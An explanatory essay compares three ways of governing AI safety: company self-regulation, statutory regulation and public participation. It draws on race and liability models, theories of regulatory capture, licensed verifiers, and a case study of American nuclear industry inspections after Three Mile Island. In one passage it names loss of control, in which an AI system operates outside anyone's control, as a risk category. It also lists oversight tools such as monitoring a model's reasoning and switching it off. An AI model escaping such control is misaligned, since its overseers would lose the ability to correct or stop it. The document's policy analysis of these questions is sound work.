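# Who should keep AI safe: companies, governments or the public?

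## The three approaches and how to compare them

AI safety governance covers the rules and institutions that determine how developers test AI systems, when they may release them, and who is accountable for any harm. Most of the debate concerns general-purpose AI, meaning models that can write, program and do many other kinds of work. Governments initiated a scientific review of this technology at a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. That review, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), sorts the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use includes cyberattacks and help with biological weapons. Malfunctions include loss of control, in which an AI system operates outside anyone's control. Systemic risks, such as disruption of the labour market, are more diffuse.

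Many of the gravest risks appear first in frontier models, those at or near the highest level of general capability at the time. Hadfield and Freedman, in *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance*, point out that most people with a deep understanding of these systems work for the firms that sell them. Governments can legally restrain those firms but know much less about the systems. The public would bear much of the harm from a disaster but has little direct say in the decisions.

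### Companies, statutes and the public

A voluntary company programme is a set of safety rules that companies write or sign themselves and are not legally required to follow. The usual example in AI is the safety framework, a published document in which a company states which model capabilities it treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model has them. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. That year, several developers could not rule out from their own tests that new models might help novices make biological weapons, and they released the models with extra safeguards. No regulator had to act, but companies can also change their own frameworks.

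Under statutory regulation, the law sets duties and a public body enforces them, with the power to punish or forbid. Under the European Union's AI Act, for instance, the European Commission can evaluate a model, restrict access to it and fine its provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

The definition of statutory regulation includes the power to punish or forbid because governments sometimes call a rule mandatory without it. In October 2026 a White House task force on AI told companies that they must disclose and remedy security incidents involving their models, and described this as a national security obligation. Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, relayed a report by the news site Axios and noted that the task force's statement specified no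 penalties or means of enforcement. Such an instruction may well change what companies do, but it is political pressure rather than statutory regulation.

Public participation means any arrangement that gives people outside companies and agencies a say, from consultation to a binding vote. A modest example is the European Commission's consultation on a draft form on which certain users of high-risk AI systems must assess the systems' effects on people's fundamental rights. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission is inviting comments until 15 January 2027. It can ignore all the comments, whereas a binding vote would take the decision away from officials. A citizens' assembly, in which people chosen by lot hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations, usually gives the public more influence than a consultation but less than a binding vote.

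The government and public approaches overlap, because voters choose the legislators who write statutes. Hadfield and Freedman rely on this link when they argue that only government can close what they call the democratic deficit, which arises when private companies make choices about values on everyone's behalf. But an election every few years may not give people enough say over a particular technology, which is the reason to treat public participation as a separate approach.

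### Mixed forms

Most working safety systems combine the approaches. In one old arrangement, experts in the trade write detailed standards and the state enforces them. Hadfield and Freedman give the example of American fire codes, which a private body called the NFPA drafts and state fire marshals adopt into law. In finance, a private non-profit organisation called FINRA regulates thousands of brokerage firms under the supervision of a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission.

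Under this arrangement, the state could end up enforcing whatever suited the industry. Wong, in *Regulatory gaps and democratic oversight*, argues that companies' informal rules can become law, along with the corporate priorities behind them. She thinks the risk is worse in AI because policymakers rarely have the technical skill to judge the rules and may come to leave the decisions to industry. That dependence can lead to regulatory capture, in which a regulator favours the interests of the industry it oversees. Capture can happen without bribery, because an agency that can learn about a product only from its maker may come to see the product as the maker does.

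A third-party audit is a check of a company's safety claims by an outside body, whoever pays for it. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. An auditor that wants to keep a client has a reason to be lenient, so it matters a lot who selects the auditor and who can dismiss it.

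Hadfield and Freedman propose to hand part of that power to the state. The government would define the outcomes it wants, on biological risk or child safety for example, and license several competing "independent verification organisations" to design and run the tests. It could revoke the licence of a verifier that misled it, lost its independence or let its methods fall out of date. Developers would have reasons to take part even if they weren't ordered to. Under a bill in Ohio, a developer that submits to verification would earn a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, meaning a court would assume the developer had been careful unless the person suing it showed otherwise.

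Freedman runs Fathom, an organisation that promotes this model. The case for it doesn't resolve the problem that developers who can choose their verifier can look for a lenient one. The remedy is for the government to revoke lenient verifiers' licences, but to identify them it needs some of the technical knowledge it lacks, and that lack was the reason for using private verifiers.

Outsiders can also take seats on official bodies. The AI Act has an Advisory Forum, which elected two co-chairs in November 2026 for two-year terms: Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, to represent non-commercial views, and Catarina Santos Nunes of the Portuguese analytics company Starkdata, to represent commercial ones. This gives organised groups a voice, but the Forum only advises, and a campaigner with a seat is not an ordinary member of the public. Companies have also set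 up bodies of outsiders, such as Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions to remove or keep posts on Facebook and Instagram. Wong credits the Board with speed and wide discretion, and notes that critics doubt its independence because Meta funds it.

### Six tasks

Keeping AI safe involves at least six tasks, and the same people don't have to do all of them.

| Task | What someone has to settle | An example in AI |
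|---|---|---|
| Setting the standard | What a developer must do or prove | A company's safety framework names dangerous capabilities |
| Testing | Whether a given model meets the standard | An outside auditor examines a new model |
| Deciding on release | Whether the model may go out now | Managers, or a regulator, approve a launch |
| Learning from accidents | What went wrong and who else needs to know | California's SB 53 makes developers report critical safety incidents to the state |
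| Enforcing | What happens to a developer that falls short | The European Commission can impose a fine |
| Deciding how much risk is acceptable | What chance of disaster is worth taking, and for what benefit | A legislature or a citizens' assembly debates the limit |

Testing a model requires access to it and a great deal of skill, which favours the developer, but the developer also has the most to gain from a pass. To enforce rules, companies can expel a member from a voluntary scheme, but they have no power over a rival that never joined, whereas a statute binds everyone within its scope. An engineer may be the best person to estimate the chance that a model will help someone build a weapon, but has no better claim than anyone else to decide how much of that risk is acceptable in exchange for faster medical research. It is harder to decide who should handle accidents, because a regulator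 can compel a company to report them, but fear of punishment may make the report less candid.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills before the US Congress that divide the tasks differently. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and hold models to government standards. The MONITOR Act would leave testing to independent verification organisations but require official approval before any advanced model's release. This is a form of pre-market approval, which bars a product from sale until a regulator has accepted evidence that it is safe. The FRONTIER Act would also use independent verifiers, and would set no binding federal safety standards.

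Campaigners for strict regulation also split the work. In a September 2026 letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and other organisations asked Congress to let the government, not AI companies, set binding safety standards (ARI, 2026). They also asked for mandatory, independent audits, but did not insist that officials carry them out.

The tasks overlap. Whoever designs a test partly sets the standard, because developers will build their systems to pass the test. A company whose framework states when it will stop has also made a judgement about acceptable risk, whether or not it says so.

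### Six yardsticks

The same six yardsticks apply to every approach: harm prevented, expertise, speed, independence, power to enforce, and legitimacy.

Preventing harm is the purpose of AI safety, but it is the hardest criterion to measure because the worst outcomes are rare and nobody can count the disasters that did not happen. Expertise is easier to observe. According to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, the EU's model evaluation unit had 36 staff when the EU's powers over general-purpose models were about to begin. The number of staff is weak evidence of their skill, but it limits how many models they can examine closely.

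Speed matters because models change within months. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it became law, a delay that Hashim and colleagues consider the act's biggest problem. The power to issue emergency halting orders would take effect almost immediately. The companies that signed a White House accord on 29 September 2026 had about three months to hire auditors. This comparison makes the accord look somewhat better than it should, because hiring an auditor is a much smaller job than building a system of inspection.

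Independence means that whoever judges a product does not gain from a favourable verdict. Statutory regulation does not guarantee it. In an open letter described by Uuk, civil society groups, researchers and members of the European Parliament complain that the AI Act's most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves, and ask the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims. Power to enforce is the ability to make a company do something it would rather not. The White House accord has little of this power, because eNCA's *US, China, EU* (2026) reports that it carries no penalties, though President Trump called it "morally binding".

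A decision is legitimate if the people it puts at risk have reason to accept it. They may have good reason to accept even an unpopular decision if they had a fair hearing and can vote out whoever made it. Popularity is also not enough to make a decision legitimate, because a popular product may impose risks on people whom nobody consulted.

An approach that does well on one yardstick often does worse on another. The people with the most expertise tend to work for the industry, or used to, which makes them less independent. Wong observes that lawmaking is slow partly because democratic procedure requires legislators to hear many views, so some of the delay is necessary for legitimacy. Adding up scores on the six yardsticks would therefore be misleading. A fast decision is of little use if no one can enforce it, and a reader might reasonably accept a much slower decision if it meant better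 testing of a model that could do irreversible harm.

### Where the major powers stand

As of December 2026, the United States has no federal AI statute. It relies on company pledges and executive orders, while several states enforce their own laws. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The European Union has one broad statute, now partly in force, and has delayed its rules for high-risk systems. *What are the emerging regulations to rein in AI harms?* (Chee, 2026) explains that China also has binding rules, spread over several regulations that the Cyberspace Administration oversees. They cover matters including labelling AI content and protecting minors.

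### What different kinds of evidence can show

Theory can explain why a company might cut corners on safety when its rivals do, or why a regulator might come to favour the firms it supervises. But it cannot show how often either happens, or how strong these incentives are compared with professional pride or the fear of scandal.

The histories of nuclear power, aviation and medicines add evidence from real organisations that managed real hazards over decades, but this evidence is weaker than a trial. Suppose an industry founds its own inspectorate and accidents fall by half over the next ten years. The inspectors may have caused the fall, but engineers also improved the machines, the government may have tightened the law, and the accident that prompted the reform may have frightened managers into taking more care. There is no second such industry to compare, and nobody can rerun the decade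 without the inspectors. In a randomised trial, researchers choose by lottery which factories to inspect. With enough factories, the two groups are alike in everything except the inspections, apart from chance differences, so a clear difference in accidents afterwards is probably due to the inspections.

Statistical studies without random assignment fall between histories and trials. They may cover thousands of firms, but if careful firms are more likely to join a voluntary programme, its members will look safer even if the programme does nothing. Trials have limits too, because they usually measure common harms over a few years in one place, and no government will assign nuclear regulators at random to learn which ones prevent meltdowns. Results from factories may also not apply to AI, where products change several times a year.

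The record of AI companies and AI laws is direct evidence, but it is short, and much of it comes from the companies themselves. Bengio and colleagues call this an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act early may lock in measures that do not work, while governments that wait for firm data may leave people exposed in the meantime. A single serious accident can show which safeguards failed and who found out when, but not how often safeguards fail, and the accidents that safeguards prevented leave no comparable record.

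Polls measure what people say they want, often about systems they have had little reason to think about, and the answers can change with the wording of the questions. Public deliberation gives participants information and time to think first, but it involves far fewer people. Both mainly provide evidence about legitimacy. To learn whether the public's choices also make a technology safer, researchers would have to study what happened after those choices took effect.

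## What theory predicts about companies, regulators and the public

A serious AI accident would mostly harm people outside the company that caused it, so a company can care about safety and still spend too little on it. Most theories of regulation start from this problem and propose some way to correct it, through lawsuits, fines, agreements among rivals or a formal role for the public.

### The price of a safety test

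In this invented example, a company is about to release an AI model. It could first spend $10 million on thorough testing, which would cut the chance of a serious accident from 5% to 1%. An accident would cost society $1 billion, of which the company would pay $100 million.

The fall in risk is worth 40 to society (4% of 1,000), four times the test's cost of 10. But it is worth only 4 to the company (4% of 100), so testing leaves the company 6 worse off. If a rival skips the test, reaches the market sooner and takes 15 in sales from the company, the company ends up 21 worse off.

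A law can punish companies that skip the test. If inspectors catch 30% of offenders, an offender loses 30% of the penalty on average. The penalty must therefore exceed 20 to outweigh a saving of 6, and 70 to outweigh a saving of 21. Doubling the chance of detection halves the penalty needed in each case.

| Situation | Net cost of testing to the company | Penalty needed at a 30% chance of detection | Penalty needed at a 60% chance |
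|---|---|---|---|
| No effect on sales | 6 | more than 20 | more than 10 |
| Untested rival takes 15 in sales | 21 | more than 70 | more than 35 |

Detection matters most where penalties are low, as in California, where SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation. Violations are more likely to be detected when employees can report a skipped test without losing their jobs and when outside groups read companies' safety reports closely. The public can strengthen a law this way without voting. Pre-market approval goes further by removing the incentive to skip a test, since a company cannot sell an untested model.

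The example assumes that everyone knows the odds, but nobody knows them for frontier models. If testing cut the chance of an accident by only half a percentage point, it would be worth 5 to society, less than its cost of 10. Many disputes about AI regulation are really about how much testing reduces the risk. The example also assumes that companies care only about money, but some engineers and managers would insist on the test anyway.

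### Racing against rivals

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modeled the pressure from rivals in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of care from 0 to 1. Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus care wins. The winning team's AI causes a disaster with a probability of 1 minus the team's level of care. For each team, a disaster is worth 0, winning safely is worth 1, and a rival's safe win is worth 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams.

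Suppose the teams know one another's skill and the leader is ahead by d. If the leader chooses care s, the runner-up can overtake it by cutting its own care to just below s − d. Winning that way is worth about s − d to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s, where e is the enmity between the teams. The runner-up holds back only if s is no greater than d/e, so the leader must keep its care at or below that level to stay ahead. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader's care is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.25, care rises to 0.8 and the chance of disaster falls to 20%.

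Extra teams can make the race more dangerous, partly because they tend to narrow the leader's margin. Surprisingly, the danger also grows when teams know more about their own and one another's skill. This weakens the case for companies being open about everything, but the result concerns knowledge of capabilities, and publishing safety test results might have a different effect.

These results depend on the strong assumptions that one winner takes everything, each added bit of care slows a company by the same amount, and no outside body can step in. If several companies can make money from similar models, a company loses less by coming second. If customers pay more for a reliable model, the extra revenue makes up for some of the speed lost to care.

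Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), asked when rivals would cooperate on safety instead. They thought cooperation more likely when developers trust one another, gain a lot if all are careful and lose a lot if all are careless. They also thought it more likely when a developer loses little by being the only careful one and gains little by being the only careless one. In the worked example, the obstacle is the 15 in sales that a company loses if only it tests and gains if only its rival does. When both companies test, neither loses sales and each is only 6 worse off than if neither had tested. But either could still gain 21 by cheating, so a law that binds both still needs a penalty above 70.

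### When self-regulation should work

So far, the two companies have no reason to regulate themselves, because both are better off if neither tests. A shared reputation can change that. Suppose an accident at either company would also cost each of them 150 in lost public trust. Testing makes accidents rarer, so if both companies test, each saves 4 in direct costs, 6 in trust it would have lost through its own accidents, and 6 in trust it would have lost through its rival's. The total saving of 16 is more than the test costs. American nuclear operators were in roughly this position after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, since an accident at any plant could have turned the public against all of them.

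Even then, a company could gain 15 by skipping the test while its rival complied. An industry body that caught 30% of cheats would need a penalty greater than 50 to deter them. Expulsion might be enough if insurers or customers responded to it. Self-regulation is easier with few companies, because they can watch one another and each suffers more of the damage its own accident does to the industry's reputation. Frontier AI has few leading developers, which helps only if they all join.

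A credible threat of law also gives companies a reason to regulate themselves. In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) assume that campaigning for new rules takes citizens time and money. Companies can prevent a campaign by voluntarily doing just enough that it is no longer worthwhile. As an invented example, suppose a law would be worth 30 to citizens and campaigning for it would cost them 12. If companies voluntarily took measures worth 18, citizens would gain nothing more by campaigning. If campaigning cost 25, measures worth 5 would be enough. Companies therefore offer less when the public finds it harder to organise.

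Maxwell and colleagues also found that companies cut their releases of toxic chemicals when membership of conservation groups rose. The researchers took rising membership as a sign of a growing threat of regulation. The finding fits the theory, though places with many conservationists may also have customers and managers who dislike pollution.

Lyon gave examples in *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* (2003), an article for the magazine *Regulation*. After a gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal killed thousands of people, a survey found that Americans trusted the chemical industry about as little as they trusted tobacco companies. The industry's trade association responded with a programme called Responsible Care, which all its members had to join. One of the programme's main aims was to prevent heavier regulation.

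A single company may instead want stricter regulation. In 1988 DuPont, the largest producer of the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, volunteered to stop making them by 1999. DuPont was well ahead in developing substitutes, and its promise suggested to governments that a ban would be affordable. In 1990 they agreed to a complete phase-out, which hurt DuPont's competitors more than DuPont. Lyon thinks the environmental gain probably outweighed the loss of competition, but sees no guarantee that this will always be true. An AI company that tests its models heavily and then asks for a law requiring everyone to do so may want to make AI safer, gain an advantage over its competitors, or both.

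Lyon is less hopeful about government-sponsored voluntary programmes. In the United States these tend to appear when politicians cannot pass anything stronger. The Clinton administration, for example, turned to subsidies and voluntary schemes after it gave up on an energy tax in 1993. If companies expect a lenient programme to replace a defeated bill, they have more reason to fight the bill. The White House accord of September 2026 might fit this pattern. It would look more like self-regulation under threat if its signatories believed one of the bills before Congress could pass.

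### Lawsuits or rules

Governments can also make companies pay for the harm they cause and let them decide which precautions to take. If the company in the example had to pay the full 1,000, testing would save it 40 in expected payments, so it would test even if it risked losing 15 in sales to a rival. Testing would be worthwhile for a company without a rival if it expected to pay at least 250 of the 1,000, and for a company with a rival if it expected to pay at least 625.

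Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, which a law journal published in 1984, set out four considerations for choosing between liability and regulation:

- **Knowledge.** Liability is better when companies understand the risks of their work better than officials do, because it leaves the choice of precautions to them.
- **Ability to pay.** Regulation is better when a company could not pay for all the harm. A company with assets of 200 cannot lose more than 200, however large the court's award, so testing would save it at most 8.
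- **Chance of a lawsuit.** Regulation is also better when victims are unlikely to sue, for instance because they cannot tell who harmed them.
- **Administrative cost.** Courts have work to do only after someone has been harmed, whereas a regulator has to check careful and careless companies alike.

Developers of frontier AI know far more than officials do, which favours liability. But a disaster could cost more than any company owns, and victims of a cyberattack might never learn which model the attackers used. Both possibilities favour regulation. The case for it is therefore strongest for the largest harms, even though officials may understand those harms poorly.

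In Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, using both liability and regulation is generally best, though either can be the better choice if only one is used. A legal minimum restrains companies that would escape paying for harm they cause, and the prospect of a lawsuit gives a company that knows its product is unusually dangerous a reason to do more than the minimum.

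### Regulatory capture

All of this assumes that the regulator wants to protect the public. The Chicago economist George Stigler disputed that in 1971. *Democracy and Industry Capture of the Executive* quotes him calling the state's power a "potential resource or threat to every industry". An industry has strong reason to use that power for its own benefit, for example to keep out new competitors.

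The industry also tends to be better organised than the public. In the worked example, a rule that required testing would cost the company 6 million dollars and save everyone else 36 million. If 36 million people shared that benefit equally, each would save only one dollar, so hardly any of them would write a letter to support the rule, while the company would hire a lobbyist to oppose it.

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, accept that capture is real but think scholars find it too easily. Stigler proposed inferring a regulation's purpose from who gained from it, but every regulation moves money around, so someone always gains. Scholars have also relied on an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer and soon to be attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law behind the Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney expected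 the commission to come to share the railroads' point of view. Carpenter and Moss point out that this prediction by an interested observer does not prove that the commission did so.

One proposed test for regulatory capture has three parts. First, the accuser should state what the public interest requires, in terms that evidence could prove wrong. Second, policy should have moved away from that and towards the industry's interest. Third, the industry should have sought the change on purpose, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused much of it. By this test, a licensing rule that only the largest AI companies could afford would not prove capture, though it would be a good reason to look for it.

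Carpenter and Moss also distinguish between strong capture, in which the public would be better off with no regulation or an entirely new system, and weak capture, in which the industry has reduced but not eliminated the benefits of regulation. They expect weak capture to be common. An agency that was lenient with AI companies but still got half of them to test their models might be weakly captured, and abolishing it would make people less safe.

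They acknowledge that their test may miss some real cases because it requires intent. For example, it could miss an agency that drifts towards developers' views only because it depends on them for information, which may be the more likely problem in AI. Reiss (2012), however, argues that close ties between regulators and industry sometimes serve the public, since companies can warn officials about unintended consequences. She regards it as an empirical question when such ties help.

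Companies can also weaken regulation without influencing any agency directly. Wong describes "regulator shopping", in which companies choose to operate where the rules suit them. Governments may then loosen their rules to attract investment.

### The enforcement pyramid and the third seat

Even an independent regulator has to decide how tough to be. Companies hide their problems if it punishes every slip, and some will ignore it if it only persuades. Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite developed the idea of responsive regulation, in which the regulator starts gently and escalates when that fails. In *Responsive regulation*, Braithwaite pictures this as a pyramid, with cheap and frequent measures such as advice and persuasion at the base, warnings and fines higher up, and a sanction such as the loss of a licence at the top. The regulator rarely uses the top sanction, but companies cooperate with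 the milder measures because they know it is there.

Ayres and Braithwaite explain the logic with a repeated game. In each round the agency and the company either cooperate or cheat. Each earns R if both cooperate and P if both cheat. If only one cheats, it earns T and the other earns S. When each side copies the other's previous move, cooperation can last only if the weight they give the next round, relative to the present one, exceeds both (T − R)/(T − P) and (T − R)/(R − S). With the common textbook values of T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, these fractions are 1/2 and 2/3, so the next round must count for more than two thirds as much as the present one.

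That weight includes the chance that there will be a next round. A company that expected the coming year to decide the AI race would care little about tougher inspections in three years' time, so the pyramid would have much less influence on it. Regulators normally start at the base, trying a mild measure until it fails. This is sensible if failure means a polluted stream that people can clean up, but much less so if one failure could kill thousands of people. For such risks, a regulator would need to begin near the top, perhaps by requiring approval before release.

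The pyramid also increases the danger of capture. Cooperation grows when the same officials deal with the same companies for years and can use their judgement, but officials also become too friendly with companies under these conditions. Rotating staff or limiting their discretion would reduce capture but also damage cooperation. In *Tripartism*, Ayres and Braithwaite (1991) instead propose adding a public-interest group as a third party. The group would see the same information as the regulator, take part in its negotiations with the company, and be able to sue if the regulator failed to act.

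The group would not need to attend every meeting. In the early 1980s, Australia's federation of consumer organisations had the resources to sit on only about 50 technical standards committees at a time. It asked some of the others for their drafts and minutes. Officials kept it informed because they expected it to find out anyway and make trouble. Ayres and Braithwaite also conclude, to their own surprise, that some capture is desirable. If a company's influence makes an agency less eager to punish companies that already cooperate, the company and the agency can both gain without anyone else losing.

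They call their case "purely theoretical", and others doubt it. *Self-interest and responsive regulation* argues that they underestimate the many subtle ways in which interest groups exert influence. A group with a seat has its own donors and goals, and it could be captured too. AI also fits poorly with the conditions in *Empowering Stakeholders*, which include local issues and groups willing to cooperate. Frontier models affect people everywhere, and groups that campaign on AI disagree sharply about which risks matter.

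Someone also has to choose the public-interest group. Ayres and Braithwaite discuss having political parties name their choices in their election platforms, and giving every citizen a voucher to assign to an organisation. Public-interest groups are also usually much poorer than the companies they negotiate with. According to *Policy-making as Power-building*, governments can design their procedures to make such groups more powerful, instead of waiting for strong ones to appear.

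### Private regulators under licence

The licensed verifiers that Hadfield and Freedman propose follow an idea from *Regulatory Markets* (2023), by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. *Regulatory Markets* proposes that the government require AI companies to buy oversight from a licensed private regulator. Under the Ohio bill, verification would be voluntary, but a verified company would gain protection in court and so expect to pay less for an accident. This would make people safer only if the verifier's tests prevented more harm than the fear of lawsuits would have.

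A private regulator faces a calculation like the developer's. If it could earn 5 by being lenient but would lose a licence worth 50 if caught, it will be strict only if it believes the government has more than a 10% chance of catching it. Counting accidents is a poor way to detect leniency when accidents are rare. A lenient regulator overseeing ten companies, each with the 5% annual risk of an untested model, would still have about a 60% chance of a year without an accident, compared with 90% for a strict regulator whose ten companies each had a 1% risk. The government would have to examine the tests themselves, so it would still need its own experts.

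### The case for public participation

Sherry Arnstein's *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969) is still the usual starting point for judging how much say people have in a decision. She drew on American programmes for poor city neighbourhoods and described eight rungs. The lowest two (manipulation and therapy) only look like participation. On the next three (informing, consultation and placation), people hear about a decision or give their views but cannot make officials act on them. On the top three (partnership, delegated power and citizen control), people share in the decision or make it. The EU's consultation on its draft assessment form would be on the fourth rung, consultation.

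Arnstein's ladder measures how much power citizens have over a decision. A higher rung is not necessarily safer, because people with complete control could still choose badly. Arnstein also admitted that the ladder simplifies by treating citizens and officials as two uniform groups.

The main democratic argument is that people need a practical way to challenge decisions that affect them and to have those decisions reviewed or overturned, which does not require everyone to take part. For AI, that might mean a right to see the evidence behind a release, to appeal to a court or to make a regulator explain itself. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, draws on the philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that people are dominated when someone else can interfere in their lives at will. This is true even under a kind master, because he can change his mind. Good intentions would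 therefore not excuse a company that releases a dangerous model and answers to nobody outside.

Most people know little about AI. That is a serious objection to having them judge whether a test would detect a dangerous capability, but a much weaker one to having them decide how much risk is acceptable. In practice, though, the two tasks are hard to separate. People cannot sensibly accept a 1% risk if they don't know whether to believe the figure, and they would have to rely on experts for it. Rost thinks this problem will get worse as AI systems surpass the people who evaluate them, because people cannot contest what they do not understand.

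Participation also takes time. A citizens' assembly may need months, and a developer might release several models while it meets. This is a good reason not to ask the public about each release, but a weaker reason not to ask it for general limits in advance, which regulators could then apply quickly.

The people who take part may also not represent the public. Open consultations attract those with spare time, strong views or an employer who pays them to respond. Choosing participants by lot solves much of this problem, although many of those invited decline, and a small group can still rely too heavily on whoever briefs it. The other approaches also face this objection. Wong notes that the largest companies often lead self-regulation because they can best afford research and advocacy, and nobody chose them to represent the public.

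### Scoring AI self-governance

Two papers from 2026 compared company self-governance with the alternatives by rating each against fixed criteria. Rost rated six arrangements as strong, adequate, strained or failing on six criteria: legitimacy, accountability, the power to correct or halt a system, people's ability to contest decisions, whether the right level of government decides, and resilience. The voluntary commitments of frontier developers did worst. They failed on legitimacy, accountability, people's ability to contest decisions, and resilience, and were strained on the other two. The EU's AI Act was strained on three criteria and failed none. American regulation of medical devices that use AI was strained on only one.

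In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) listed 20 technical means of overseeing AI models in use, such as checking customers' identities, filtering outputs and switching a model off, and judged how useful each would be under four kinds of governance. He found that seven could be primary tools under national regulation, five under international agreements, and ten under cloud platforms that set conditions for the models they host. Only one, monitoring a model's written reasoning, could be a primary tool under industry self-regulation. Twelve others could play a supporting part under self-regulation, and three kinds of cryptographic proof would be impossible because they need a trusted outside verifier.

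The low scores follow partly from the definitions. Rost gives a failing grade for legitimacy when private actors make decisions of public importance without democratic authorisation, and a purely voluntary programme can hardly avoid that. Ansari defines self-regulation as having no independent certifier and acknowledges that accredited auditors could raise its score. The auditors that companies have promised the White House might raise that score if they turn out to be independent.

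Each set of ratings is also one person's judgement. A second rater checked some of Ansari's other ratings, but not his comparison of the four kinds of governance. Rost says he cannot tell whether voluntary commitments score badly because they are weak institutions or because they deal with the most capable systems.

Scores like these help show exactly where two people disagree, because each rating has a stated reason that a critic can attack. They measure how an arrangement is designed, and neither author counted accidents. Neither author rated public participation as a separate approach, so the scores cannot be used to rank it against companies or regulators.

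## Nuclear power: industry inspections, licences and local consent

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Cooling water escaped, the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency supply, and about half of the reactor's core melted. Little radiation reached the public. Eighteen months earlier, a valve had stuck open in the same way at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a similar reactor. The operators there noticed in time, but nobody warned the crew at Three Mile Island.

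In 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island, the companies that ran America's nuclear reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a private non-profit body that inspects their plants. They already had a regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors and can close them. But they had learned from the accident that one careless company could turn the public and the government against all of them. The political scientist Joseph Rees named his study of the period *Hostages of Each Other* after this predicament.

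Trout (2025) points out in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that since 1975 federal law had required every nuclear plant operator to help pay for a very large accident at any plant. The operators would owe the money only afterwards, and despite this shared risk they created no effective body to police one another until an accident had happened.

### How INPO works

Every company licensed to run or build a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Their chief executives fill its board, and their dues provide most of its roughly $110 million budget. INPO is therefore not independent of the industry, but it has plenty of expertise. It described its work in a chapter of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in 2026. INPO has about 375 staff, roughly ten times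 as many as the EU's AI model evaluation unit had when enforcement was about to begin. Many of these staff are on loan from member companies for 18 to 24 months, and INPO expected to borrow another 650 people for short visits in 2025.

INPO and its members agree on written standards, which often go beyond the law. About every two years, a team visits each plant to compare it with those standards. The largest reviews use 18 to 25 specialists, including people who do the same jobs at other companies' plants. They watch the staff at work and put control-room crews through simulated emergencies.

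INPO then rates the plant from 1 (excellent) to 5 (the margin of safety is substantially reduced) and gives the rating to the company's chief executive in private. According to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007), the ratings grew out of a 1983 workshop at which it gave each chief executive an assessment of his own stations.

INPO relies mostly on embarrassment to get bad plants to improve. The chief executive of a plant with a poor rating has to face other chief executives, who know that an accident there would hurt them too. If the executive does nothing, INPO can go to the company's board of directors or call the company before INPO's own board. As a last resort, it can suspend the company's membership. It had never done so by 2007, but the threat is serious because Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), an insurer owned by its policyholders, covers only INPO members.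 NEIL also considers INPO's inspection reports when it sets premiums.

INPO also sends its members the kind of warning that never reached Three Mile Island. Members must file an initial record of the most urgent events within six business days. INPO analyses the events and sends out recommendations. For the more serious events, every member must act on the recommendations, and inspectors check whether it has done so at their next visit.

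INPO's reports and ratings are confidential. INPO argues, plausibly, that plant staff would be less frank if outsiders could read its reports. But people living near a plant cannot find out that it has a 5, the worst rating, so they cannot respond by putting pressure on its owner or moving away.

### Peach Bottom

In December 1984 INPO's inspectors found clear signs of decline at Peach Bottom, the Philadelphia Electric Company's plant in Pennsylvania, which had two working reactors. They told the company's chief executive, and a year later they rated the plant 5. Its rating improved to 4 in late 1986, but on 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down because control-room operators had been sleeping on duty.

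INPO had identified the bad management but not the sleeping. INPO's president, Zack Pate, set out the history in a January 1988 letter to the company's board, and the company's president forwarded the letter to the NRC (Austin, 1988). Six General Electric engineers, whom the company had hired to make the control room more professional, had raised the alarm. They complained to the company's managers, and when that failed they went to the NRC.

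The NRC had missed chances of its own. Thomas Murley, who ran its reactor office, told Maryland's members of Congress in 1988 that an inspector had seen an operator apparently asleep in June 1985. The operator claimed he had been pretending, to fool the inspector. A year later the NRC fined the company $200,000 for a series of operator errors. A memo by one of the commission's lawyers also records an unproven, third-hand story that an operator had twice had to wake a sleeping NRC inspector (Gutierrez, 1987, *Allegation of NRC Inspector Sleeping in Peach Bottom Control Room*).

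Unlike INPO, the NRC had the power to shut the plant down. After INPO had spent 27 months trying to persuade the company to change, the NRC closed both reactors with one order. The company could not restart them until the NRC approved its recovery plan. The NRC objected to the first plan, partly because the company did not admit in it that senior managers had failed. INPO had reached the same view and rated the plant 5 again that September.

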